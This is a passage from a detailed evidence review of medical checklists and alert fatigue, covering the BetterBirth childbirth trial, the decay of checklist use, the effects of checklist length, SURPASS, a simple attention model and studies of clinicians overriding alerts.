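Selection probably explains much of the Dutch result. If completing the checklist caused the whole difference, the odds ratio of 0.44 would mean it more than halved deaths, which is more than even perfect care could plausibly achieve. Patients with incomplete checklists showed no benefit, although a team that leaves one box empty may have done everything else on the list. If the checklist saved lives by catching omissions, most of those patients should have had most of the benefit.

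### The BetterBirth trial

A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the checklist. The largest such trial tested WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist, which covers 28 practices, such as washing hands, measuring the mother's blood pressure and giving her oxytocin after the birth to prevent heavy bleeding. Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, studied 120 government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, a state with high death rates among mothers and newborns. They matched the facilities in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to get the programme, called BetterBirth. Atul Gawande was again among the researchers.

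The programme lasted eight months. Coaches, most of them nurses, visited twice a week at first and eventually once a month, encouraging staff to use the checklist and helping them identify obstacles to good care. On average they made 42 of the 43 planned visits to each facility. They provided no clinical training, money or supplies, apart from copies of the checklist. Nurses who were not involved in the coaching watched births in 15 of the pairs and scored staff on 18 of the practices. They did this two months after the programme began and again at 12 months, four months after the coaching ended.

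The exact adherence figures come from the abstract of the trial's paper, *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (2017), and the other figures come from the full text.

| | 2 months, during coaching | 12 months, after coaching ended |
|---|---|---|
| Practices performed, BetterBirth facilities | 72.8% | 61.7% |
| Practices performed, comparison facilities | 41.7% | 43.9% |
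| BetterBirth facilities: checklist used at admission | 56.8% | 17.4% |
| BetterBirth facilities: checklist used within an hour of birth | 74.3% | 35.1% |
| BetterBirth facilities: oxytocin given soon after birth | 79.5% | 53.9% |

Coaching with a checklist changed what staff did, at least while somebody was watching. After the coaching ended, checklist use at admission fell by more than two thirds, but adherence to the practices fell by only 11 percentage points. Many attendants had evidently learned to carry out some of the practices without the list. Recorded compliance can therefore also understate improvement, since a facility with few completed forms may still be giving better care than it used to.

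The improvement in care did not measurably reduce harm. The main outcome was stillbirth, the death of the mother or baby, or a severe complication for the mother within seven days. This happened in 15.1% of births in the BetterBirth facilities and 15.3% in the others, a relative risk of 0.99 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18). The best estimate is therefore that the programme made almost no difference. But even with outcomes for 157,145 mothers and their babies, results varied so much between facilities that the interval includes the 15% reduction the researchers had hoped for.

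The drop in adherence after coaching does not explain this result. Semrau and colleagues looked separately at births during intensive coaching, during tapered coaching and after coaching stopped, and found no difference in outcomes in any period.

Staff may have behaved better than usual in front of the observers, who saw only daytime shifts in a quarter of the facilities. The researchers tried to test this by comparing the programme's effect on outcomes in facilities with and without observers, and found no difference. This is only weakly reassuring, because outcomes would have been equally poor in both groups if staff in every facility went back to their old habits whenever nobody was watching.

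A more convincing explanation is that the programme improved some steps but not the ones that had to follow. Staff measured blood pressure much more often, but they did not give more magnesium sulphate, the drug that prevents seizures in women whose blood pressure is dangerously high. Even with coaching, they cleaned their hands properly in only 35% of births. Most newborns were placed against their mother's skin, but only 19% were still there an hour later. Semrau and colleagues also point to gaps in technical skill, poor supplies and the quality of the hospitals that took the most difficult cases. They reject the conclusion that the practices themselves are useless, because each is supported by its own evidence. A practice that saves lives in general can still save few in a clinic that lacks the drug or the skill to act on what the check reveals.

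### Fewer stillbirths when observers were present

*The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, February 2026, with Semrau as one of the senior authors) combined BetterBirth with two smaller randomised trials, in Indonesia and Pakistan. Staff in facilities with the checklist performed 24 percentage points more of the 15 practices measured in all three trials. Across roughly 170,000 births, deaths did not differ significantly. But in the facilities and months in which observers were recording births, the checklist group had 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 (interval 1.1 to 18.5).

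Perhaps the checklist prevented stillbirths when staff used it properly, but they did so only when someone was watching. The observers' presence alone can't explain the difference, because they watched the comparison facilities too. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that better detection of high blood pressure, or more careful monitoring of the baby's heart, could have saved some babies. If they are right, low adherence at other times hid a real benefit.

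There are several reasons to doubt the estimated fall in stillbirths of nearly 10 per 1,000. The average rate in these facilities before the trials was about 16 per 1,000, so the checklist would have had to prevent more than half of all stillbirths. Perinatal deaths, which combine stillbirths with deaths in the first week of life, fell by fewer than three per 1,000 in the same months, and that fall was not statistically significant. The two falls should have been about the same size unless more newborns were dying, and the estimates show no sign of that. Many of the practices that improved most, such as taking the newborn's temperature, happen after the birth and can't prevent a stillbirth.

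The choice of facilities could also have produced the result. The observers in Indonesia and Pakistan went to facilities with enough births to watch, and those in India worked in one of the trial's five regions. Random assignment makes two whole groups of facilities comparable, but a subset may differ by chance. The stillbirth result was also only borderline after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes in two samples. The result isn't yet good evidence that the checklist saves lives when staff use it properly, but it is a good reason to measure adherence throughout the next trial, which is under way in sub-Saharan Africa.

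### How checklist use fades

Compliance decay is a fall in checklist use or adherence over time after introduction, training or coaching. The hospital in Addis Ababa had one of the steepest falls. Bashford and colleagues spent five months consulting staff about the checklist's content, held a day of training and supervised its use in the operating room for two weeks. Staff filled in a form for 41 of 46 operations under general anaesthetic (89%) in May 2012, the first full month, but for only 7 of 38 (18%) in November.

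The true fall was probably smaller, because Bashford and colleagues left 46 undated forms out of the monthly figures, staff had put some others in patients' notes, and the operating log included short procedures that did not require a checklist. But use almost certainly declined, even though the volunteers who had helped to introduce the checklist were still at the hospital. The staff did not dislike it, either. After a month, all 16 people who returned a questionnaire said that it made patients safer. The researchers suggest that people may have felt that the problem was solved, that trained staff or local leaders may have left, and that the hospital may at times have run out of paper forms or even pens.

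In the Tunisian hospital, average use was 42.5% during 15 months of training and support and 29.4% in the four months afterwards. It had peaked at 60% after eight months, so the decline seems to have begun while support was still in place. Aouicha and colleagues do not attribute the decline to the end of the programme, because they had no comparison group and other things may have changed.

Checklist use does not always decline. *Can Checklists Solve Our Ward Round Woes?* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2022) reviewed nine studies of checklists for surgical ward rounds, the daily visits in which doctors review each patient. Two of the studies measured use again three months to two years after the initial period and found it still at 72% to 75%. In one, the checklist was a sticker in the patient's notes, where doctors had to write anyway. In the other, the team kept a laminated list in the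 office where shifts hand over to each other, and revised it after each round of testing. Either feature might have helped sustain use, though neither study tested this. Both studies measured what doctors wrote down, so doctors could have done fewer of the checks without the records showing it.

The Ethiopian checklist had 22 items both when staff used it for nearly every operation and when they had almost abandoned it. The Indian facilities also had the same list during and after the coaching. Something other than a growing list must have caused these declines in use, most likely the loss of support, at least in India. Length could still matter if people give up a long list sooner than a short one once the coaches leave.

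None of these studies varied the number of items, so an AI company whose reviewers had stopped paying attention to a 60-item list could not conclude from them that cutting it to 20 would help. To find out, researchers would have to assign similar teams lists of different lengths, provide them all with the same support, and keep observing them after the support ends.

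## How the number of items affects a checklist

No published trial seems to have given similar hospital teams a short and a long version of the same checklist and counted deaths or complications. Some researchers have kept the content the same but studied no patients, while others have followed thousands of patients, but other things changed along with the list's length.

### Experiments with short and long lists

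The best-controlled experiment examined checklists for marking medical students. In *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability* (Hurley, Giffin and colleagues, 2015), 57 emergency doctors watched four ten-minute videos of a student examining a patient and marked which items on a list the student had done properly. A panel had written 40 items for each video and ranked them by importance. Each doctor got only the top 20 items for two randomly chosen videos and all 40 for the other two.

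Doubling the length of the checklist made almost no difference to the doctors' accuracy. They marked the 20 core items correctly 85.6% of the time with the short list and 84.5% with the long one. That gap could be due to chance, and it is well below the five points that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The choice of video made a much larger difference. With the short list, accuracy ranged from 72% for a patient with vertigo to 93% for one with knee pain. The videos ran for ten minutes with either list, so doctors with the long list were almost as accurate despite having half as much time for each item, unless some of them replayed the video against instructions.

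They may have coped because they had nothing else to do. Hurley and colleagues cite a study by Vu and colleagues (1992) in which the people marking the students were also playing the patients. The checklists had between 5 and 30 items, and accuracy fell as the lists got longer. Someone who is acting while watching a student has less attention for the checklist, and so does a nurse who runs one while preparing for an operation.

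Rousey and Sharma (2018), in *Is Less More When Using and Creating Checklists?*, ran a smaller test with much longer checklists. They gave 20 people lists of 25 to 300 items for finding design faults in websites. People with shorter lists missed faults, and people with longer ones gave up on their lists. The paper gives no figures, and the longer lists also had more specific questions, so the test can't show where between 25 and 300 items a list becomes too long. But it does show that a list can fail by being too short as well as too long.

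The closest evidence from patients comes from 65 hospitals in Catalonia that tried to reduce infections after planned bowel surgery. They used a care bundle, a set of practices that every eligible patient should get, and staff recorded each practice on a checklist. The bundle had six measures from July 2016 and ten from July 2018. *Comparison of two bundles for reducing surgical site infection in colorectal surgery* (Flores-Yelamos, Gomila-Grange and colleagues, 2024) found that infections fell from 10.0% of patients with six measures to 8.2% with ten (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.69 to 0.91). Recorded compliance rose after the list grew.

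The longer bundle had less effect on the worst outcomes. Infections deep in the abdomen, the most dangerous kind, went from 5.4% to 5.0%, which was not a statistically significant change, and the death rate stayed at 0.6%. When the researchers analysed the measures separately, only one of the four additions, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine in alcohol, was associated with fewer infections. Careful hair removal, glucose monitoring and changing instruments before closing the wound were not. The share of keyhole operations also rose over these years, from 75% to 81%. Perhaps the chlorhexidine accounted for most of the improvement and the other three additions did no harm.

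### Where the recommended numbers come from

Checklist designers often hear that a list should have five to nine items. Atul Gawande popularized this rule of thumb in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), giving the limit of working memory as the reason. That limit goes back to the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold seven things in mind at once, give or take two.

Miller's limit is a poor reason to keep a written list short, because it applies to things people have to remember, and a checklist spares them from remembering. A nurse reading out item 15 doesn't need to keep the first 14 in mind. Working memory matters more when somebody runs a list from memory, or when a team has to weigh many answers together before deciding. Gawande's own account was also less strict than the rule people took from it. Daniel Boorman, the Boeing checklist designer he consulted,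 thought the right length depended on how much time the crew had. The 19 items on WHO's surgical list exceed the rule's limit in total, but not at each pause point, where there are about six on average.

The rule that a care bundle should have three to five elements comes from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, the American organisation that introduced bundles in 2001. According to *Barriers and facilitators to the successful development, implementation and evaluation* (Gilhooly, Green and colleagues, 2019), the institute wanted a few practices that clinicians already agreed on, so that hospitals would not lose time arguing about them. That is a sensible reason to leave out disputed items, but it has little to do with how many undisputed ones people can manage.

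Gilhooly and colleagues reviewed 99 studies of bundles and found that hospitals with longer ones had lower compliance. The rank correlation between the number of elements and compliance was −0.47 in one group of studies and −0.65 in another, where −1 would mean that every increase in length went with a fall in compliance. Pop-Vicas, Abad and colleagues (2020) report in *Colorectal bundles for surgical site infection prevention* that 92% of patients got every element of a three-element bundle, but only 19% got every element of a nine-element one.

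Much of this contrast is arithmetic. A patient counts as getting the whole bundle only if staff do everything in it, so longer bundles have more ways to fail. If staff did each element 90% of the time, and missing one made them no more likely to miss another, they would complete a three-element bundle for 73% of patients and a nine-element bundle for 39%. Patients with the longer bundle would still get more elements on average, 8.1 instead of 2.7. On the same assumption, the hospital with 19% was doing each element about 83% of the time, compared with 97% for the hospital with 92%. That gap is much smaller than the nearly fivefold gap in completed bundles, and patients with the longer bundle got more care in total.

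Patient outcomes don't support a low limit either. Pop-Vicas and colleagues found the largest fall in infections with bundles of 11 or more elements. In *The effects of care bundles on patient outcomes*, Lavallée, Gray and colleagues (2017) compared bundles for many conditions and found no difference by length. The risk of a bad outcome, relative to ordinary care, was 0.64 with three elements and 0.67 with five. Both reviews rest mostly on weak before-and-after studies, and a hospital that takes on 11 measures at once is probably more determined than most. In the few randomised trials that Lavallée and colleagues could pool, bundles had no clear effect (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.71 to 1.34). The content of a list can also matter more than its length. One of the pooled trials, which tested a bundle against surgical infections, ended early after patients who got the bundle had more infections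 than the others.

*Implementation of checklists in health care; learning from high-reliability organisations* reports interviews with experts from high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. All of them thought it crucial to limit a checklist's length. One blamed inexperienced colleagues who keep asking for a fuller list, and warned that "too many additions may result in a long and useless checklist". These are opinions based on long experience with checklists, including seeing them grow.

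### What hospitals add and what they remove

Surgical checklists have grown longer. *World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist Modification* examined 155 of them, collected through online searches and requests to hospitals, and found that every one differed from WHO's original. The median list had 36 items, compared with 28 on WHO's list when counted the same way. Hospitals had typically added 13 items and removed five.

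Most of the popular additions were items to confirm. Hospitals had added an item about implants or special equipment to 84% of the lists, one about preventing blood clots to 75%, and one about the patient's position to 63%. The item they removed most often was the pulse oximeter check, which they cut from 75% of lists. Removing it may be harmless in a rich hospital, where the anaesthetist would be unlikely to begin without a pulse oximeter.

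The next four removals are more worrying. The items came from the part of WHO's list in which the team shares its concerns about the case, and each was missing from between 39% and 48% of the lists. About one in eight lists no longer included the surgeon among those who should take part, and 79% no longer included the scrub nurse or technician, who handles the instruments.

So the lists became longer while many of them lost questions meant to start a conversation. If WHO's checklist works mainly by getting people to talk, these hospitals may have kept the less useful part and added to it. But the researchers studied documents and did not watch operations or count complications, so the effect on patients could be anything from serious to nil. A team might discuss the risks of a case without a printed prompt, or at a separate briefing that morning. The figures also don't show that any hospital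 removed a question to make room for something else.

Changing a checklist can also have benefits unrelated to its length. In *International perspectives on modifications to the surgical safety checklist* (Turley, Elam and Brindle, 2023), surgical staff said that revising the list together could make the team more cohesive and more willing to use it. The hospital in Addis Ababa had also consulted its staff, but they still stopped using the list.

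In a Canadian trial, Morgan and colleagues added items to the WHO surgical safety checklist for patients who go home on the day of surgery. Nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists had helped to choose the new items, but staff said them aloud less than 10% of the time, according to an editorial by Pysyk, Davies and Armstrong (2013), *Application of a modified surgical safety checklist*. Outcomes such as pain and nausea did not improve enough to matter. Pysyk and colleagues suggest that the list had become unwieldy and that staff did not think the new items important. They also doubt that a surgical safety checklist could do much about pain or nausea. Because staff hardly used the new items, the trial does not show whether they would have helped.

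### Long lists that seem to help

The best-known argument against short checklists is SURPASS, the Surgical Patient Safety System, a Dutch set of checklists with about 90 items. Nobody has to go through all of them. Individual clinicians complete their own short lists before and after the operation, the team completes another in the operating room, and each list comes just before the patient moves to the next stage of care. This timing helps catch errors that the WHO checklist comes too early or too late to catch. For example, a surgeon who forgot to stop a patient's blood thinner a week before the operation can't fix that at the Time Out.

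The original Dutch study found significant falls in both complications and deaths. *Effect of Comprehensive Surgical Safety System on Patients' Outcome*, a later study in India, found a significant fall only in complications. *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* (Storesund, Haugen and colleagues, 2020) classifies the Dutch study as a before-and-after study, like WHO's pilot.

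In Norway, where WHO's checklist was already compulsory, Storesund and colleagues added the SURPASS lists for before and after surgery in three departments of one hospital, one department at a time, without randomising the order. The unadjusted complication rate rose from 14.7% of 3,892 operations to 16.5% of 5,117. After the researchers adjusted for the kinds of patients and operations and for changes over time, the odds of a complication were 27% lower with SURPASS (odds ratio 0.73, interval 0.54 to 0.98), but deaths did not change.

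The adjustment was necessary because neurosurgery had grown from 16% to 37% of the operations. Complications also rose over the same period in units that did not use SURPASS. But the adjustment turned a rise in complications into a fall, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model, and the upper end of the interval is close to no effect.

Staff also left much of SURPASS incomplete. They completed all five pre-surgery lists in only 5.6% of operations, and completed none of the three post-surgery lists in 27%. Pysyk and colleagues cite an earlier study by the Dutch group in which staff gave lack of time as the main reason for more than a third of unfinished checklists. If the Norwegian benefit is real, most of it came from partly completed lists.

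A second argument for longer lists comes from the BetterBirth trial in India, in which coaching improved care but did not reduce harm. In *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, Semrau, Miller and colleagues (2020) analysed 3,274 births that nurses had observed in 30 of the trial's facilities. In 166 of these births, the baby was stillborn or died within a week. Each additional practice that staff performed, out of the 13 that apply to every birth, was associated with 18% lower odds of such a death (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.72 to 0.93).

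The odds ratio varied with the kind of practice. For direct care, such as taking the mother's blood pressure or cleaning one's hands properly, it was 0.73 for each further practice. For preparing supplies, such as a clean towel or blade, it was 0.88, and the interval included 1, meaning no effect. The researchers linked no single practice to fewer deaths, but this is weak evidence that individual practices had no effect, because some groups had so few deaths that the researchers did not run statistical tests on individual practices. Staff had started a partograph, a chart of the progress of labour, for only 14 women, too few to show much about its effect.

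The trial gives a reason to doubt that staff should do as much as possible and that no item is dispensable. Coached staff were at first about 31 percentage points ahead of staff elsewhere, which would be about four extra practices out of 13. If each extra practice had cut the odds of death by 18%, four would have cut them by more than half (0.82⁴ ≈ 0.45), but the trial found no such fall.

Most of the association is therefore probably not cause and effect. Semrau and colleagues accept that a high count may simply reflect a better-run facility, and that deaths can lower the count as well as result from a low one. Babies who weren't weighed were three times as likely to die in their first week, because staff generally don't weigh a baby who has died. The researchers also point out that coached staff did best at preparing supplies, the part with the weakest link to survival. The same caution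 applies to a similar pattern for bowel surgery in *Leveraging a nationwide infection surveillance program*, where 16.7% of patients who got none of six measures had infections, compared with 6.2% of those who got all six.

*Quality Evaluation of a Checklist for Intubation Preparation in Graduate Medical Education* provides stronger evidence that a long list can change behaviour. In this randomised simulation, 57 trainee doctors prepared to put a breathing tube into a patient's airway, about half of them with a 42-step checklist. Those with the list completed 22 steps on average, compared with 14 for the others, even though the list was far longer than any rule would allow. They still left out almost half the steps. Both groups did about equally well at giving oxygen beforehand, preparing suction and confirming the tube's position, so the list seems to have helped more with other steps. The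 study did not test a 15-step version, which might have helped as much.

### An illustration with fixed attention

A simple model helps show when another item is worth adding. Suppose a team divides a fixed amount of attention equally among its checklist items, and the benefit from each item is proportional to the attention it gets. The team has 20 items worth 100 units in total, or an average of five each. These numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted the model to a real checklist.

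When somebody adds a 21st item, each of the others gets only 20/21 of the attention it had before. If the new item would be worth 2 units with a full share of attention, the total falls from 100 to (100 + 2) × 20/21, or 97.1. The item might well prevent some harm by itself, but this team would be safer without it. If it would be worth 8 units, the total rises to 108 × 20/21, or 102.9. In general, adding an item worth v to n items worth V in total changes the total from V to (V + v) × n/(n + 1), which is an improvement only if v is greater than V/n, the average worth of the existing items.

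An item's value here is the difference that listing it makes, so listing a vital check that everyone already does has little value. Ho, Sherman and Wyman studied a possible example of this in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, using more than 95,000 food-safety inspections around Seattle. In 2005, the health department put half of its inspection items on a checklist and left inspectors to recall the rest. The checklist had no detectable effect for items whose content had stayed the same.

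The result changes with the assumptions about how people spend their attention:

| Assumption | Total after adding an item worth 2 | Total after adding an item worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, benefit proportional to attention | 97.1 | 102.9 |
| Equal shares, but half the benefit comes from the first quarter of the attention | 99.5 | 105.4 |
| Most important items first, with time for only 20, the least of them worth 3 | 100 | 105 |
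| A colleague with time to spare does the new item | 102 | 108 |

If returns diminish, as the second row assumes, and the benefit grows as the square root of attention, a new item needs to be worth only about 2.5 units, half the average, to improve the checklist. This fits Hurley's study, in which doctors lost almost no accuracy on the core items when they had half the time for each. But checks may instead be useless unless each gets its full share of time, in which case a team that divides its time evenly among 21 items gets nothing from any of them.

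In the third row, adding items never does harm, because the team drops whatever matters least. This assumes people know which items matter most and do them first. A team that works down the page will instead drop whatever comes last. If the last item is worth 15, adding an item worth 2 earlier in the list lowers the total to 87.

The fourth row illustrates the argument for SURPASS. Dividing a list among people helps when some of them have attention to spare. If five busy colleagues have four equally valuable items each and one of them gets the new item worth 2, the total is 97.6, hardly better than before they divided the list. Spreading the work over several days can help for the same reason, since a surgeon may have a free minute the day before an operation but not just before the incision. It doesn't help a surgeon who is busy on both days.

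Items that work only together are another exception to the rule. In the Indian facilities, for example, measuring a woman's blood pressure prevents no seizures unless someone then gives the drug, and staff who never measure it won't know when to give it. Suppose two such items are worth nothing separately and 12 units together. Adding one lowers the total to 95.2, and adding both raises it to 101.8. A manager who tested the items one at a time would reject both, and a manager shortening an existing list might remove one and lose the value of both. Semrau and colleagues also suggest that deaths may fall only once staff perform more than about 85% of the practices, which they did in fewer than a fifth of the births.

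A team's attention may not be fixed, since the team can spend longer on a longer list. *Optimizing ward rounds*, a 2025 review, covers 51 studies of checklists with 6 to 29 items for doctors' rounds, and none of the studies that timed the rounds found a significant change in how long they took. The lists either replaced something else doctors would have done or added too little time to measure. Researchers have also studied whether people respond less to each prompt as prompts multiply, but more directly with alerts than with checklists.

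### Order, grouping and lists for emergencies

Aviation researchers have paid more attention to where an item comes on a checklist than to how many items there are. Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener studied flight-deck checklists by watching crews, interviewing them and examining accidents. According to Pysyk and colleagues, they concluded that a crew is most likely to complete the first item, and that the chances fall as the list goes on because interruptions have more time to occur. In the Canadian trial, the added items were the 12th, 13th and 16th boxes of the briefing, which may partly explain why staff so rarely said them aloud. The Copenhagen teams sometimes skipped the last stage.

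*The Redesign of a Checklist for Evaluating Driver Impairment* includes guidelines to divide a long checklist into groups of items with similar functions and to put the most critical items as near the beginning as possible. These guidelines are based on observation and accident reports, and nobody seems to have tested them by reordering the same items and counting errors. They can also conflict with the order of the work. For example, surgical staff can't count the sponges until the surgeon has finished with them, however critical the count is. A separate pause point solves this by letting the late item come first in a new section of the checklist, provided that the team does stop.

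Timing matters for the same reason. Airline crews go through the pre-takeoff checklist between leaving the gate and reaching the runway, when they have the least to do. A longer list at that point is less of a burden than a short one in the middle of another task.

A hospital can also keep an item off the routine list and bring it out only when somebody needs it. In *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*, Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues wrote crisis checklists for emergencies such as cardiac arrest, severe bleeding and a dangerous allergic reaction, which are too rare for any one doctor to have much practice with them. The full set is long, but a team opens only the page for its emergency, and staff don't need to look at the set on an ordinary day.

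The researchers tested the crisis checklists with 17 operating-room teams in a simulator. Each team handled a randomly assigned half of its emergencies with the lists and the other half from memory, and reviewers checked the recordings for 47 key steps. Teams missed 6% of the steps with the lists and 23% without them, and every team did better with the lists. Because each team was compared with itself, differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. But most of the reviewers could see which teams had the lists, and we can't tell from simulated patients whether the lists would reduce deaths.

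These lists also work differently from the WHO checklist. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* distinguishes "read-do" lists, which people follow step by step as they act, from "do-confirm" lists, which they use afterwards to check that they have finished. Someone treating a rare emergency may not know the next step, so a read-do list can supply knowledge as well as catch lapses. An item on such a list could be far more useful than one that reminds an experienced surgeon of a daily routine.

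Rousey and Sharma proposed something similar for their website reviewers, who had marked many items as not applicable. The reviewer would first answer a few questions, such as whether the site has a menu or a form, and the software would then show only the relevant items. This allows detailed items without a long list, but a wrong answer at the start would hide a whole group of items.

Crisis checklists have the same weakness, because somebody has to recognise the emergency and think to open the list. Gawande and colleagues wrote two for teams that don't yet know what is wrong, one for dangerously low blood pressure and one for low oxygen. Even in the simulator, where the lists were within reach and everyone expected a crisis, some participants started using the list and then put it down. Others asked who should read it aloud, and whether to open it at the first sign of trouble or only when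 the team had run out of ideas.

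## Alarm fatigue and what causes it

Alarm fatigue is a reduced response to alarms or alerts among people who receive many of them, especially uninformative ones. Hospital computers can log every alert they show and what the doctor did next, so researchers know more about how people respond to a growing number of alerts than about how they respond to a growing checklist. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death at an American hospital that made the news in 2010. The patient's monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

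Much of the research concerns messages on a doctor's screen. A drug alert warns that a prescription may be dangerous, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug or already takes another that interacts with it. A reminder suggests care the patient is due, such as a flu vaccine. Doctors can usually override either one, which means dismissing it without following it.

### Overload and desensitisation

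*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates two explanations for alarm fatigue. One is overload, in which doctors get more messages than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss important ones. The other is desensitisation, in which doctors respond less to a message the more often they see it, even if they get few other messages.

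If overload is the cause, doctors should accept a smaller share of alerts when they get more of them at once, when their patients are more complicated and when more of the alerts are uninformative. An alert that appears alongside few others could stay effective for years. If desensitisation is the cause, doctors should respond best to a new alert in its first few months and less well afterwards, however few alerts they get in total.

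The two causes also need different remedies. A hospital should remove uninformative alerts or lighten the work if its doctors are overloaded, but if they are desensitised, it should retire old alerts or change how they look so that doctors notice them again. Choosing the wrong remedy could make things worse, since making an old alert brighter would further distract a doctor who is already overloaded.

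Ancker and colleagues also mention probability matching, the tendency to act on a signal about as often as it has proved worth acting on. This can look like desensitisation, because people respond less to a new alert as they learn that it is mostly useless. But their response rate should then level off, and only a more accurate alert would raise it again.

### The New York study

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, 112 primary-care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) received 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

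Clinicians who got more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit (rate ratio 0.70, interval 0.60 to 0.82), after the researchers adjusted for other differences between clinicians. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, which were reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. Clinicians who had more patients or visits in a year did not have lower acceptance, though yearly totals don't show how rushed each visit was.

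If the 30% figure is causal, an extra reminder can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. The median clinician got 3.2 reminders per visit. One more would raise the number shown by 31% but cut the share accepted by 30%, so clinicians would accept about 8% fewer reminders overall. This would be a real example of a possibility in the attention model, where a new item takes away more from the others than it adds. At the upper end of the confidence interval, however, the total would rise by about 8%.

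The researchers looked for desensitisation by following six reminders that the network introduced during the study. Only one showed the early peak and later fall in acceptance that desensitisation would produce. It was a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and Ancker and colleagues think acceptance fell because patients who came in later had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the other three showed no clear pattern. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. The clinicians also typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been desensitised to new ones from the first day.

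The evidence for overload also has weaknesses. The study compares clinicians without randomly assigning them to get more or fewer reminders. Cause and effect could also be reversed. A reminder about an overdue test presumably keeps appearing until somebody orders the test, so clinicians who ignore reminders would see more of them, and more repeats. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Fatigue could explain this, but so could a lasting reason to override the reminder, such as a patient who refuses vaccines.

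The drug alerts can't settle the question because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left almost no room for acceptance to fall. Clinicians who got more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, with a rate ratio of 1.91 for each extra drug alert per visit, which contradicts a simple version of overload. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured difference between clinicians may be responsible, such as having more patients who take many drugs. If so, an unmeasured difference could also account for some of the 30% figure.

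*Public health communications and alert fatigue* (Baseman, Revere and colleagues, 2013) gives some further support to overload as a cause. It found that each extra message per week was associated with 41% lower odds that a health professional would remember the content of the study's message (interval 13% to 61%). Ancker and colleagues describe the study as a randomised trial of messages by email, fax and text, but it seems to have randomised the delivery method, not the number of messages.

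### Alerts that recruit patients for trials

Some of the best evidence for desensitisation comes from alerts asking doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 doctors for 36 weeks. The doctors responded to about 50% of the alerts at first, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. The response rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks before levelling off, and was still 35% in the 36th week.

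This result does not necessarily conflict with the one from New York. The New York reminders were about caring for the patient in the room, whereas a referral to a trial mostly helps the researchers. A doctor who already knows the trial's criteria also learns little from another alert. The levelling off fits probability matching better than a steady loss of sensitivity. And although the doctors were part of a randomised study, it did not randomise how long each had been seeing the alerts, so the decline could have had another cause, such as doctors running out of new patients to refer.

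Clinicians in a more recent trial responded even less. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (June 2026) reports that clinicians in the THIRST heart-failure trial saw 1,191 alerts about 145 eligible admissions and enrolled 23 patients. Enrolled patients had typically triggered two alerts beforehand. The median across all patients was 12 alerts, or 6 after the researchers changed the protocol, so many of the later repeats did not lead to enrolment. On days when clinicians saw an enrolment alert, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated ones, which makes it hard to separate overload from desensitisation.

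If desensitisation causes alarm fatigue, we should also see more of it among people who spend more time near alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) reports a survey of 70 German nurses in which those who worked more than eight days a month were not significantly more fatigued than those who worked less. But the sample was small, and the most fatigued nurses may have cut their hours.

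Overload from uninformative alerts therefore has somewhat better support than desensitisation, but the evidence for both is mostly observational. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers have not established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, or agreed on how to measure it. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (October 2026) still calls the best number of alerts unknown.

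### When an override is the right decision

A high override rate does not prove that doctors are fatigued, because an override can be correct. The alert may warn about two drugs that the patient has taken together for years without trouble, or the doctor may accept the risk and plan to monitor it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

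Experts approved of at least 63% of allergy alert overrides in every study that judged them. For drug interaction alerts, approval ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. Each study set its own criteria, so some of this variation probably reflects differences in how experts judged the overrides rather than in the doctors' decisions.

Slight and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often, and judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. The other 158 put 45 patients at greater risk of dangerously low blood pressure, 34 at risk of serotonin syndrome (a toxic reaction to certain drugs) and 26 at risk of heart damage. Nobody could have identified these dangerous overrides from the override rate.

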